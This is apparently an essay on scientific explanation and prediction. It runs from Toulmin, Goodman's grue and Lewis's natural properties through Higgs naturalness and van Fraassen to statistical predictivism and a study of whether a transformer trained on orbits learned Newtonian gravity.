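If scientists at different times take different things for granted, a theory might count as an explanation in one century and not in another. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, called this the "intellectual fashion" view, and admitted that the name was uncharitable. He accepted that scientists can have good reasons to prefer one ideal of explanation to another, usually because it leads to better predictions. But he saw no reason except prejudice to regard some phenomena as more natural or self-explanatory than others. He thought all phenomena need explaining equally, even though science can't explain them all at once.

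Purtill (1971), in *Toulmin on Ideals of Natural Order*, also complained of subjectivism, and added that Toulmin's account doesn't fit the recent history of physics. Toulmin wrote as though basic theories seem self-evident to the scientists who use them, but hardly anyone has found quantum mechanics self-evident.

Purtill's point is good, but Toulmin could give up self-evidence and keep the rest of his account. Most physicists do not ask why one radon atom decayed today and its neighbour didn't. They accept chance as the normal course of events for atoms, however strange they find it, and would look for a cause only if the decays departed from the usual rate.

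The charge of subjectivity conflates what people think needs explaining with whether a proposed explanation is correct. People's views about what needs explaining have changed, but that does not change which explanations are correct. Aristotelians asked what keeps an arrow moving, and Newtonians do not, but the answer "the air pushes it" was wrong in both periods because air slows arrows down.

Evidence can also count against an ideal itself. In a lecture posted online by the Tanner Lectures (2024), Toulmin said that the stability of the solar system "went without saying" from the early seventeenth century to the early twentieth. Henri Poincaré tried to solve the motion of three bodies under gravity, a problem that bore on whether the planets would stay in their orbits. The mathematics failed to support the assumption of stability, and his work became a starting point for chaos theory.

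Einstein's theory of gravity provides an even clearer example. For Newton, a falling stone departs from natural motion, while a stone on a table has two forces that balance. For Einstein, the falling stone is moving naturally, and the table pushes the other stone off its natural path. The accelerometer in a phone registers no acceleration while the phone falls and 9.8 metres per second per second while it lies on a table. This doesn't prove Einstein's theory, but it gives a physical reason for grouping the stones as he does.

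Such reasons accumulate over time. The philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that a hypothesis gains support from its fertility, its continued success in guiding research over a long period. Newton's ideal was fertile because departures from straight-line motion turned out to follow one simple law of gravity. Wilson (1969), who defended Hempel's deductive model against Toulmin, went further in *Explanation in Aristotle, Newton, and Toulmin*. He argued that Aristotle's framework becomes incoherent when anyone tries to fit Newton's mechanics into it, and that this helps explain why people abandoned the framework so quickly.

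This reply answers the charge that anything goes for Toulmin, but it also implies that naturalness isn't a virtue separate from predictive success, since that success is what justifies an ideal. Friedman noticed that Hanson had come close to this conclusion. Hanson thought that a new theory begins as a "black box" that only produces answers, becomes a "grey box" as its predictions succeed, and ends as a "glass box" that sets the standard for what people call understanding. That may be how scientists come to feel that they understand, but it doesn't show that the feeling is right, since they could also get used to a theory that leaves out the causes.

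### Natural classification

Two theories can agree about which events need explaining and still divide the world into different kinds. Duhem called a classification "natural" if its order reflects a real order among things. He compared physicists with zoologists. Grouping animals by where they live would put whales with sharks, while grouping them by anatomy puts whales with bats. Both systems classify every animal, but only the anatomical one follows how the animals are related.

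Pierre Duhem thought that physics could not prove a classification natural, but that success in predicting new laws was the best sign that it was. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light for a prize. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, deduced from it that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, as bright as if the disc were not there. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. If the theory had only been a convenient arrangement of known laws, its correct prediction of the spot would have been a very unlikely coincidence.

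### Grue emeralds

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that even predictions depend on how we choose to classify things. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is either green and examined before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2030, or blue and not examined before then. An emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. If 10,000 green emeralds support the claim that all emeralds are green, they also seem to support the claim that all emeralds are grue. But the first claim implies that an emerald first dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

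The same trick works on explanations. "All emeralds are grue, and a jeweller examined this emerald in 2020, so it is green" is a valid deduction that uses a generalisation. Nobody would accept it as the reason the stone is green. Hempel could say that the generalisation isn't a law, but he could not define what a law is.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since the definition of "green" would also mention one in a language with different basic words. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

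Goodman's own solution was to prefer words with a better record of use in past predictions, which he called entrenchment. "Green" is well entrenched and "grue" is not. This describes people's habits but gives no reason to expect the world to fit them. Friedman's complaint about fashion applies more strongly to Goodman than to Toulmin, because "grue" would have yielded exactly as many correct predictions as "green".

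A better reason for preferring "green" is what we know about emeralds. Their colour comes mostly from small amounts of chromium, which absorb some colours of light and let green through, and the chromium is the same whenever a stone is dug up. The grue hypothesis therefore conflicts with a great deal of chemistry. This chemistry doesn't fully solve Goodman's problem, because someone could redefine "chromium" and "absorb" in the same way. At some point we have to treat some properties as better than others without deriving this from the observations.

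### Lewis's invented predicate

David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he used this idea to define laws of nature. There are many true ways to systematise the facts about the world, and those that say more tend to be more complicated. Lewis held that the laws are the regularities in the system that best balances simplicity with strength, or how much the system says. This would explain why the regularity about the bald school board isn't a law, since adding it would complicate the system and gain almost no strength.

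But simplicity depends on vocabulary, and Lewis showed how serious a problem this can be. Let T be any theory, however complicated, and let F be an invented predicate that applies to all and only the things in worlds where T is true. A "world" here is a complete way things could be, and every world contains at least one thing.

- In a world where T is true, F applies to everything.
- In a world where T is false, F applies to nothing.
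- "Everything is F" is therefore true in exactly the worlds where T is true.

Let T be the whole truth about the world, including the positions of all the grains of sand and the hair of every member of the Greenbury School Board. Let F be a predicate such that "Everything is F" rules out just as much as T does. With only one predicate, that sentence could hardly be simpler. A system with it as the only axiom is then both the simplest and the strongest, so simplicity and strength don't need to be balanced. Every truth follows from that axiom, so every true regularity is a law, which Lewis said "must be wrong."

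David Lewis concluded that we may compare theories for simplicity only if we write them in terms of perfectly natural properties, of which mass, charge and similar properties from physics are likely examples. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them from these. Without this restriction, we could make any theory T look simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to everything if T is true and to nothing otherwise, then restating T as "everything is F". But defining F from mass and charge requires writing out all of T, so the restated theory is no simpler.

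Requiring that a theory's consequences follow by steps a person could write down does not solve Lewis's problem. The requirement excludes "Everything is F" on its own, because no one can deduce the date of an eclipse from it without first knowing what F means, and explaining what F means requires T. But the person who invented F can add its definition and count only the axiom when she measures simplicity. The engineer who fitted a model to the positions of Mars could do much the same, since "At every time t, Mars is at f(t, θ)" looks shorter than Newton's laws if nobody counts what is inside f and θ. If we do count the definitions, we have to decide which words they may use, which raises Lewis's problem again.

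Friedman's version of unification resists the trick better than one might expect. He counted even a single sentence as several laws if it is equivalent to a set of statements, each of which scientists could have sufficient grounds to accept without having sufficient grounds to accept the whole. If T just joins Boyle's law to Galileo's, "Everything is F" still counts as at least two laws, because experiments on gases can support Boyle's law without supporting Galileo's. But this relies on knowing which observations support which laws, and the grue example shows that which laws they support depends on how we classify things. Friedman conceded that he had nothing very illuminating to say about this part of his definition.

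Bas van Fraassen objected to Lewis's view on the grounds that scientists couldn't tell whether they had found the natural properties. They might discover the best system in their own vocabulary while the real laws were stated in another. Lewis's paper had already offered a reply of sorts, which was that physicists look for natural properties and laws together. For example, they proposed the "colours" of quarks along with the laws they appear in. This is a fair description of physics, but it doesn't rule out the possibility van Fraassen described.

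Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed in 2009 that we drop the single privileged vocabulary and let each science have the best system in its own terms. Biologists could then have laws about species even if species aren't natural in Lewis's sense. This fits how scientists work, but it again allows anyone to choose the predicate F. Lewis argues convincingly that simplicity means nothing without some limit on vocabulary, but much less convincingly that the world itself provides the limit.

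### Cancellations in particle physics

In particle physics, naturalness is about numbers, and the best-known case is the mass of the Higgs boson. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva announced the particle's discovery in July 2012. Its mass is about 125 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), or roughly 133 times the mass of a proton.

In the usual calculation, the square of this mass is the sum of a starting value and corrections that come from the other particles with which the Higgs interacts. The largest correction comes from the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. Its size is about

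3y²Λ²/4π²,

where y measures how strongly the top quark interacts with the Higgs and Λ is the highest energy at which the theory still holds. Since y is close to 1, the correction is about 0.076Λ². The observed value of the whole sum is 125², or 15,625.

| Highest energy at which the theory holds (GeV) | Top quark's correction (GeV²) | Correction divided by observed value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76,000 | 5 |
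| 10,000 | 7,600,000 | 490 |
| 10¹⁹ | 7.6 × 10³⁶ | 5 × 10³² |

The energy in the last row is roughly where physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become important. If no new physics appears below that energy, the other terms must cancel a 37-digit correction so precisely that only a five-digit number is left. A theory that requires such a precise cancellation is unnatural, or "fine-tuned".

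Some small numbers are natural. Gerard 't Hooft suggested around 1980 that a number may be very small if setting it to zero would make the theory more symmetrical. The mass of the electron meets this condition. The corrections to it are proportional to the mass, so they stay small if the mass starts out small. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known elementary particles, no such symmetry keeps the mass of the Higgs boson small.

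Reasoning of this kind had worked before. In the early 1970s, calculations of the tiny mass difference between two particles called kaons gave far too large an answer unless something new appeared at a fairly low energy. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated that a proposed new particle, the charm quark, should have a mass of about 1.5 GeV. That November, two experimental groups found a particle of about 3.1 GeV, which turned out to consist of a charm quark and its antiparticle. Gaillard and Lee had a measured mass difference to work from, so their argument rested on more than a general dislike of cancellations.

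Physicists knew well before they built the LHC that the same reasoning had failed badly elsewhere. It suggests that empty space should contain vastly more energy than astronomers' measurements allow, unless new physics appears at energies that experiments reached long ago, and nobody has found any there.

### What the collider found

Many physicists took the table to mean that the Standard Model should break down at around 1,000 GeV, an energy the LHC could reach. The most popular proposal was supersymmetry, in which every known particle has a partner. The top quark's partner produces a correction of the opposite sign, which cancels the part that grows with Λ². The remaining correction depends on the partner's mass, so the theory stays natural only if the partner isn't too heavy.

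In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice turned this into a numerical test. They asked by what percentage a quantity such as the mass of the Z boson, another known particle, would change if one of the theory's basic parameters changed by 1 per cent. By allowing a change of at most 10 per cent, they could derive upper limits on the masses of the partners. The choice of 10 per cent was a matter of judgement, but it made the expectation specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong.

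The LHC has found no partners. Its experiments have ruled out, in the simplest versions of the theory, partners of the top quark with masses up to about 1,000 GeV and partners of the gluon, the particle that holds quarks together, up to about 2,000 GeV. They also haven't found the extra dimensions or the inner structure of the Higgs boson that other natural theories lead us to expect.

Some defenders say the test was too strict. A cancellation to one part in a hundred would be disappointing, but it is still far better than one part in 10³². Others have looked for natural theories whose new particles the LHC could have missed. In "twin Higgs" models, the partner of the top quark doesn't feel the strong nuclear force, so proton collisions would rarely produce it. These models may be right, and physicists had proposed the first of them before the LHC started running. But each further revision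 of this kind makes naturalness harder to test, since physicists can nearly always propose new particles that are slightly too hard to detect.

Giudice took the results as a serious challenge. In *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era* (2017), he argued that physicists should question the assumptions behind their expectation and explore different ideas. One idea is that many universes exist with different Higgs masses, and people can exist only in those where the mass is small. Another is that the mass changed in the early universe until some process stopped it at a low value. Both are attempts to explain the small mass without new particles of the expected kind.

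Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist and prominent critic, thinks the original problem was never well defined. To call a cancellation improbable, we need to know how probable different parameter values are, and we have only one universe to learn that from. Any particular list of 37 digits is as unlikely as any other, as with Hempel's sequences of coin tosses.

A defender of naturalness can reply that ten heads in a row is still suspicious, because the coin might have two heads. An almost perfect cancellation similarly suggests a hidden reason. This is a reasonable argument for looking for one, but it makes the case for naturalness depend on how plausible the possible reasons are, and the LHC has made the most popular one less plausible.

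Critics also point out that experiments can measure only the sum of the starting value and the corrections, so the cancellation may be an artefact of how physicists do the calculation. This objection is strong if the Standard Model is complete. It is weaker if very heavy particles interact with the Higgs boson, because the corrections would then depend on those particles' masses, which are real physical quantities.

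Probably the best reason for wanting a natural theory comes from the philosopher Porter Williams, who argued in 2015 that naturalness expresses an expectation that physics on large scales does not depend delicately on physics at very small ones. Science has relied on this many times. We can explain the pressure of a gas without knowing about quarks, and engineers can build bridges without a theory of quantum gravity. If the mass of the Higgs boson depends on the thirty-second digit of some number at 10¹⁹ GeV, that is an exception to the pattern, and physicists would like to know why.

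Physicists who want an explanation for the mass of the Higgs boson may be asking for one that doesn't exist. The Standard Model is unnatural, but it has predicted the results of the LHC's collisions extremely well, and the unexplained cancellation behind the Higgs mass doesn't make those predictions any worse. People once thought that an arrow in flight needed something to push it, and they stopped looking for the pusher after Galileo and Newton developed a better theory of motion. Nobody yet has a comparable theory in which the Higgs mass is what we should expect.

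## Could science do without explanation?

Physicists can predict what happens at the Large Hadron Collider without knowing why the Higgs boson is so light. If the missing explanation doesn't make their predictions less accurate, perhaps science doesn't need explanations at all. Predictivism is the view that science needs accurate predictions and that explanation is not a separate aim.

Duhem thought that only metaphysics could explain what we observe, and that physics should not try. This view is hard to reconcile with the fact that scientists explain things all the time. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), van Fraassen defended a more defensible version, which accepts that scientists explain things. He denied only that a theory needs some special power to do so, beyond the accurate information it gives about the world.

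Van Fraassen was defending a wider position, constructive empiricism, which holds that accepting a theory means believing what it says about observable things, including those nobody has observed yet. *Constructive empiricism* gives the example of a rainbow. If we accept the optical theory of rainbows, we expect to see an arc of colours at an angle of 40 to 42 degrees, but we don't have to believe what the theory says about light itself. Many philosophers think we should believe that too, because it explains the arc. Van Fraassen therefore needed an account of explanation in which the theory's ability to explain the arc is not extra evidence that it is true.

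### Answers to why-questions

For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express different questions. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate an apple rather than a pear. The answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Someone else may want to know why he ate it rather than refusing it, and that answer has to give his motives.

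Van Fraassen represents a why-question as a triple, ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the fact the questioner asks about. X is the contrast class, which contains P and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which specifies the sort of answer the questioner wants. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want a cause (the heart pumps it) or a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues).

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is a direct answer if P and A are true, the other members of X are false, and A bears the relation R to P and X. The word "because" means only that A is relevant to the question.

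We judge the answer by how probable A is, how strongly A favours P over its rivals, and whether another answer does better. A can favour P over a rival without making P more probable. Suppose two horses, Alpha and Beta, each have a 45 per cent chance of winning a race. Rain then cuts Alpha's chance to 40 per cent and Beta's to 5, and improves the other horses' chances. If Alpha wins, the rain helps to explain why Alpha won rather than Beta, although it made Alpha less likely to win. This account improves on Hempel's, which required an explanation to make the event probable.

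### The Chevalier's tower

Van Fraassen's best-known argument is a short story, *The Tower and the Shadow*. A guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower spoils the terrace at tea-time. His host, the Chevalier, says he built the tower in 1930 to honour Marie Antoinette and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. The tower's height, the sun's course and the laws of geometry then determine the shadow's length.

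That night a housemaid tells the guest another story. The Chevalier had killed a maid he loved to the point of madness, and the tower marks the spot. He made it tall enough that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. The housemaid then disappears through the wall.

In the housemaid's story, the tower's shadow explains its height, the direction of explanation that seemed wrong for the flagpole. Van Fraassen concluded that the right direction depends on what the questioner wants to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an obvious reply, that the Chevalier's wish for a long shadow explains the height and the shadow does not. This reply is convincing because the wish came before the tower and the shadow came after it. If someone now raised the terrace, the shadow on it would change, but the tower would stay the same height. The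 story shows that we sometimes ask about purposes instead of causes, but what the questioner wants to know doesn't affect which of two things caused the other.

### Does anything go?

Kitcher and Salmon made a more general objection in 1987, arguing that van Fraassen puts no limit on the relevance relation R, so almost anything can explain almost anything. Suppose we ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and let R be astral influence. A true description of the planets' positions on that day then counts as a relevant answer.

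Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, replied that Kitcher and Salmon misread van Fraassen, who had written that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". On their reading, accepted science supplies the possible factors, and the context only selects among them. Since science doesn't recognise astral influence, van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy, as Kitcher and Salmon do. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the two misunderstood the role of context.

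Kitcher and Salmon thought that van Fraassen had a problem whether or not he restricted which relations count as relevant. If he does restrict them, they argued, he must admit that theories can have an objective virtue besides agreeing with what we observe. Lloyd and Anderson answer that we can find out which relations are objective only by consulting our best theories, which van Fraassen can also do.

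Lloyd and Anderson are right about how scientists reject bad questions, but their defence makes van Fraassen's theory much less informative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, scientists sometimes agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains something, and advice to use whatever relations science accepts won't settle that disagreement. Their defence also leaves out why science rejects astral influence, which is surely that Kennedy would have died on the same day if the planets had been elsewhere. Van Fraassen would have to treat this claim as more description, although it describes something that never happened.

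### The feeling of understanding

People often value explanations for the feeling of understanding they give. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that this feeling is poor evidence that an explanation is true. He attributed the feeling largely to hindsight bias and overconfidence.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. He described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal to several groups of people and told the groups different outcomes. People tended to think the outcome they were given had been likely all along, even when it was false. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found a related kind of overconfidence in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how these things work. After trying, people rated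 their understanding lower.

The sociologist Duncan Watts makes a similar complaint about his own field in *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*. Social scientists say they want causal explanations but usually judge an explanation by whether it makes sense of an outcome they already know. Watts accepts that people may enjoy an explanation for its own sake. He objects when they treat ease of understanding as a sign that an explanation is causally correct or will hold for new cases, because they could test both directly.

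This is good advice wherever a test is possible. It is less helpful earlier, when researchers must decide which of many hypotheses are worth testing, and Watts agrees that interpretable models help with that. Trout's argument also leaves many explanations unaffected. Hodgkin and Huxley's account of the nerve impulse would be just as good if it gave nobody a feeling of satisfaction. His argument rules out only defending explanation by the satisfaction it brings.

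### Two cultures in statistics

Predictivism has had its greatest practical success in statistics. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman described nature as a box that takes in variables x and puts out a response y. One culture of statisticians assumes a simple model of what happens in the box, such as a linear equation, and estimates its parameters from data. The other treats the contents of the box as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts y well from x. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and thought its approach had led them to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions.

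One of his reasons was that many models often fit the same data about equally well. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and dozens of these choices may produce models with nearly the same error. A researcher who reports one of these models as the mechanism has no good reason to prefer it to the others.

Breiman also argued that better predictions give better information about nature. He compared two methods on the records of 155 patients with hepatitis, 32 of whom had died. Logistic regression, a standard method, misclassified 17.4 per cent of the patients left out of the fitting, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, misclassified 12.3 per cent. The measurements that mattered most to the forest's predictions were not the ones earlier analysts had picked. This is a gain, but a measurement can help predict survival without affecting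 it, as a barometer helps predict storms without causing them.

Bradley Efron commented that the paper seemed to favour "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". Other statisticians developed the distinction between explaining and predicting. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) described how the choice of aim affects every stage of a study, from the choice of variables to the final test. Her distinction now appears in textbooks such as *Loss Data Analytics* (2018).

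One of Shmueli's examples is a study of 461 coin auctions on eBay. The researchers wanted to know what causes a high price, so they left the number of bidders out of their model. That number probably affects the price, but it also depends on the other things they were studying, such as the opening bid. Someone forecasting the final price halfway through an auction should include it.

### When the true model predicts worse

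It is natural to suppose that a true model must predict at least as well as a false one. Shmueli showed that this is wrong when we have to estimate the model from limited data. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Noise is the variation that no model could predict. Bias is the error from using the wrong form of model. Estimation variance comes from having only a sample, since a different sample would have given slightly different estimates.

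Suppose that y depends on two variables and some noise:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise.

The two variables are independent, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. The true value of β₂ is 0.1, and we have 50 observations. If we estimate β₂, our estimate has a variance of about 1/50, which adds about 0.02 to the expected squared error of our predictions. If we leave x₂ out, we are in effect setting β₂ to 0, which is off by 0.1 and adds 0.1², or 0.01. So the model that wrongly omits x₂ predicts better.

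| Observations | Cost of estimating β₂ | Cost of leaving out x₂ | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Without x₂ |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Without x₂ |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No difference |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | With x₂ |

The gain from leaving out one such variable is small compared with the noise, but it grows with the number of variables. With 20 of them and 50 observations, estimating all the coefficients would add at least 0.4 to the prediction error, while leaving out all the variables would add 0.2.

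Shmueli lists other conditions that favour the false model, including noisier data and highly correlated variables. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, we can leave out x₂ even when β₂ is 0.3. The coefficient of x₁ then rises by 0.27, which makes up for most of x₂'s contribution to the prediction, so the omission adds only 0.3² × (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.017, to the expected squared error. But anyone who used this model to plan an intervention would make a serious mistake. Raising x₂ by one unit while holding x₁ fixed would raise y by 0.3, but the model predicts no change.

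So we can't infer that a model is true because it predicts better than its rivals. But knowing more of the truth would still improve the forecasts in this example. The "true" model is true only about which variables matter, and we still have to estimate how much each one matters. Someone who already knew that β₂ was 0.1 would make better forecasts than either model. As the table shows, the advantage of leaving x₂ out also disappears as the data accumulate.

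### Two theorists

The same arithmetic shows why it is easier to account for old data than to predict new data. Suppose we again have 50 observations of y, which has a variance of 1, and we try to predict it from ten unrelated variables. Each coefficient we fit will pick up a little of the noise by chance. On average, the squared error on the data we used falls from 1 to 1 − 10/50 = 0.8, so we seem to have explained a fifth of the variation. But new data will have different noise, and the error there rises to 1 + 10/50 = 1.2, which is worse than if we had just guessed the average.

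Shmueli reports a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals. Only 52 were empirical papers that claimed to predict something, and only seven of those built or tested their predictions properly. A common mistake is to measure a model's predictive power on the same data that produced it.

The economist David Friedman (2008), not to be confused with Michael Friedman, who wrote about unification, put the issue as a puzzle. A scientist sees the results of ten experiments, devises a theory that fits them, and correctly predicts the next ten. A second scientist sees all twenty results and devises a different theory that fits them. The theories disagree about the next experiment, and Friedman asks which we should believe.

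David Friedman argues in *why prediction matters* that some people are better than others at finding correct theories, and that a successful prediction is evidence that the first scientist is one of them. If scientists picked theories at random, he says, the prediction would make no difference. Both theories would come from the same set, those that fit all 20 results, and the order in which things happened can't affect which of them is true.

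An invented example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose each experiment has two possible results. One scientist in ten is skilled and always finds the right theory. The others can fit any data they have seen but can only guess at what comes next. An unskilled scientist has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing ten results correctly. After the first scientist succeeds, the probability that she is skilled rises from 10 per cent to about 99 per cent. For the second scientist it stays at 10 per cent, because an unskilled scientist could have done the same.

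This explains why prediction impresses us, but it applies only when we can't judge the theories directly. A reader of Friedman's blog gave a good counterexample. We know that a coin lands heads either 99 per cent of the time or 99.9999 per cent of the time. After ten tosses that include one tail, the first scientist says it is the 99.9999 per cent coin and predicts that the next ten tosses will all be heads. They are. The second scientist then says it is the 99 per cent coin. He is almost certainly right, despite the first scientist's successful prediction, because the full record is more than 8,000 times as probable with that coin.

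Douglas and Magnus report in *State of the field* that philosophers still disagree about how much credit a theory deserves for this kind of success. If Friedman is right, successful prediction matters partly as a sign of our ability to see how the world works. A predictivist can accept this, but should then be less confident that this ability has no value of its own. Douglas suggests that explanations are tools for thinking of new predictions, which would give scientists who care only about prediction a reason to look for explanations.

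### When the policy changes

The forecasts in these examples are about cases like those already seen. In his comment on Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox objected that we often want to predict what will happen under quite different conditions. One of his examples was how cancer rates would change if doctors used fewer X-rays.

Economists learned this from inflation. In 1958 A. W. Phillips showed that for almost a century British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Many economists came to believe that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting more inflation. In 1967 Edmund Phelps argued that if people came to expect higher inflation, they would build it into their wages and prices, and unemployment would return to its former level. By 1975 the United States had unemployment of 8.5 per cent and inflation of about 9 per cent. In 1976 Robert Lucas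 argued more generally that people adjust their behaviour to government policy, so a pattern observed under one policy may disappear under another.

Phelps could warn economists in advance because he had an account of why wages and unemployment moved together. A predictivist could say that economists just needed more data, and could have fitted a new model once the new policy had been in force for a while. This approach works for a website that can try out a new design on a few thousand visitors. It works badly for national economic policy, because the policy has already done its harm by the time the data arrive.

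A better response is that Phelps made a prediction too, and that we admire his explanation for this reason. Explanations of this sort can be wrong, and economists who took Lucas's advice have not always forecast well. Predictivism survives if "prediction" includes predictions about what would happen under untried policies. But then a scientist has to learn what would happen under an intervention, which is most of what Woodward means by an explanation. This response is harder for van Fraassen to accept, because his standard is agreement with what actually happens. That standard covers the result of an experiment that someone will carry out next year, but not the result of a policy that no government ever adopts.

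In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues (2021) proposed that social scientists pursue explanation and prediction together. They sorted research by whether it focuses on particular causes or on predicting outcomes, and by whether its claims are meant to hold when conditions change.

| | Conditions stay the same | Conditions change |
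|---|---|---|
| **Particular features or causes** | Descriptive modelling | Explanatory modelling |
| **Predicting outcomes** | Predictive modelling | Integrative modelling |

Most work falls outside the last box. An explanatory study may show that some factor has an effect without checking how much of the outcome it accounts for, and a predictive study may be accurate only until conditions change. Hofman and his colleagues wanted more research that predicts outcomes under new conditions, and asked researchers to state clearly which kind of claim they were making.

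Shmueli had already suggested one way the two aims can help each other. If a flexible predictive model does much better than the best available theory, the theory must leave out a pattern in the data. Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths applied this idea in 2020 to millions of answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. They trained a neural network on the answers and looked for cases where it predicted people's choices much better than a simple model did. They added whatever those cases had in common to the simple model, and repeated the process until the simple model predicted about as well as the network.

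## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the underlying laws?

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses. He could not derive the ellipses from anything deeper, and they did not help with falling stones or tides. Newton later explained the orbits, falling stones and tides with a single law of gravitation. A neural network that forecasts the planets well might have learned a pattern like Kepler's, a law like Newton's, or something nobody has thought of, and its forecasts alone may not reveal which.

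### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this question by simulating ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions once a week or once every six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network behind most language models, only to predict the next position in each sequence.

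It did this very well, even for solar systems outside its training data. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would not move. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues left the planets' pull on each other out of their simulations because it is very weak. Every planet therefore followed an ellipse, and Kepler's laws were enough to predict all the data. Training rewarded the network for accurate positions, which it could predict without representing any force.

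### The inductive-bias probe

People who know a law can use it to draw conclusions from very little data. A physicist who knows the law of gravitation can use the force on a planet at one point of its orbit to work out the force at every other point. Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive-bias probe to test whether a network generalises in the same way. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way rather than another.

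A simpler case from the same paper shows how the probe works. A walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a row of five squares, and a network learns to predict legal next moves. The experimenters then label each square 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 examples, and ask it to label other sequences of moves. If the network keeps track of the walker's square, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end on the same square. The experimenters repeat this with 100 sets of random labels.

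The transformer's top prediction for the next move was always legal. But on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), it scored only 0.48 for treating sequences alike when they end on the same square, and 0.68 for telling apart sequences that end on different squares. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The data therefore contained enough information to do better, so at least part of the failure was due to the transformer.

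For the orbits, the counterpart of the square is a list of masses, relative positions and velocities, which together determine how a planet will move. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this list, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. They compared these copies with a simple model that received the list directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states.

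Results from the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict well and still fail the probe. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed board was often wrong but allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. Many boards allow the same moves, so a network can predict legal moves without distinguishing between those boards. The networks still learned a good deal about the board from being trained to predict moves. After fine-tuning, a transformer with this training could identify which colour had more pieces 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one without it.

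### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the orbit network had learned Newton's law. They fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The search ran on five samples of predictions and returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when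 it ran on predictions from a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. This wording is slightly misleading, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for numbers that follow no simple rule. The five unrelated formulas are good evidence that no short law describes the network's predictions, but not that the network contains five laws.

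Asking for the force is also a problem because its strength can't be worked out from the orbit alone. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, or Gm₂/r², so the planet's own mass cancels out. A planet a thousand times heavier than another would follow almost the same orbit around the same star, although the force on it would be a thousand times stronger. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, but the simple model had the advantage of being given the masses.

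This difficulty does not fully explain the poor results. In another experiment, the researchers trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which both move noticeably around their common centre of mass, so their motion reveals both masses. The network still did badly on the probe, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

### Was the test at fault?

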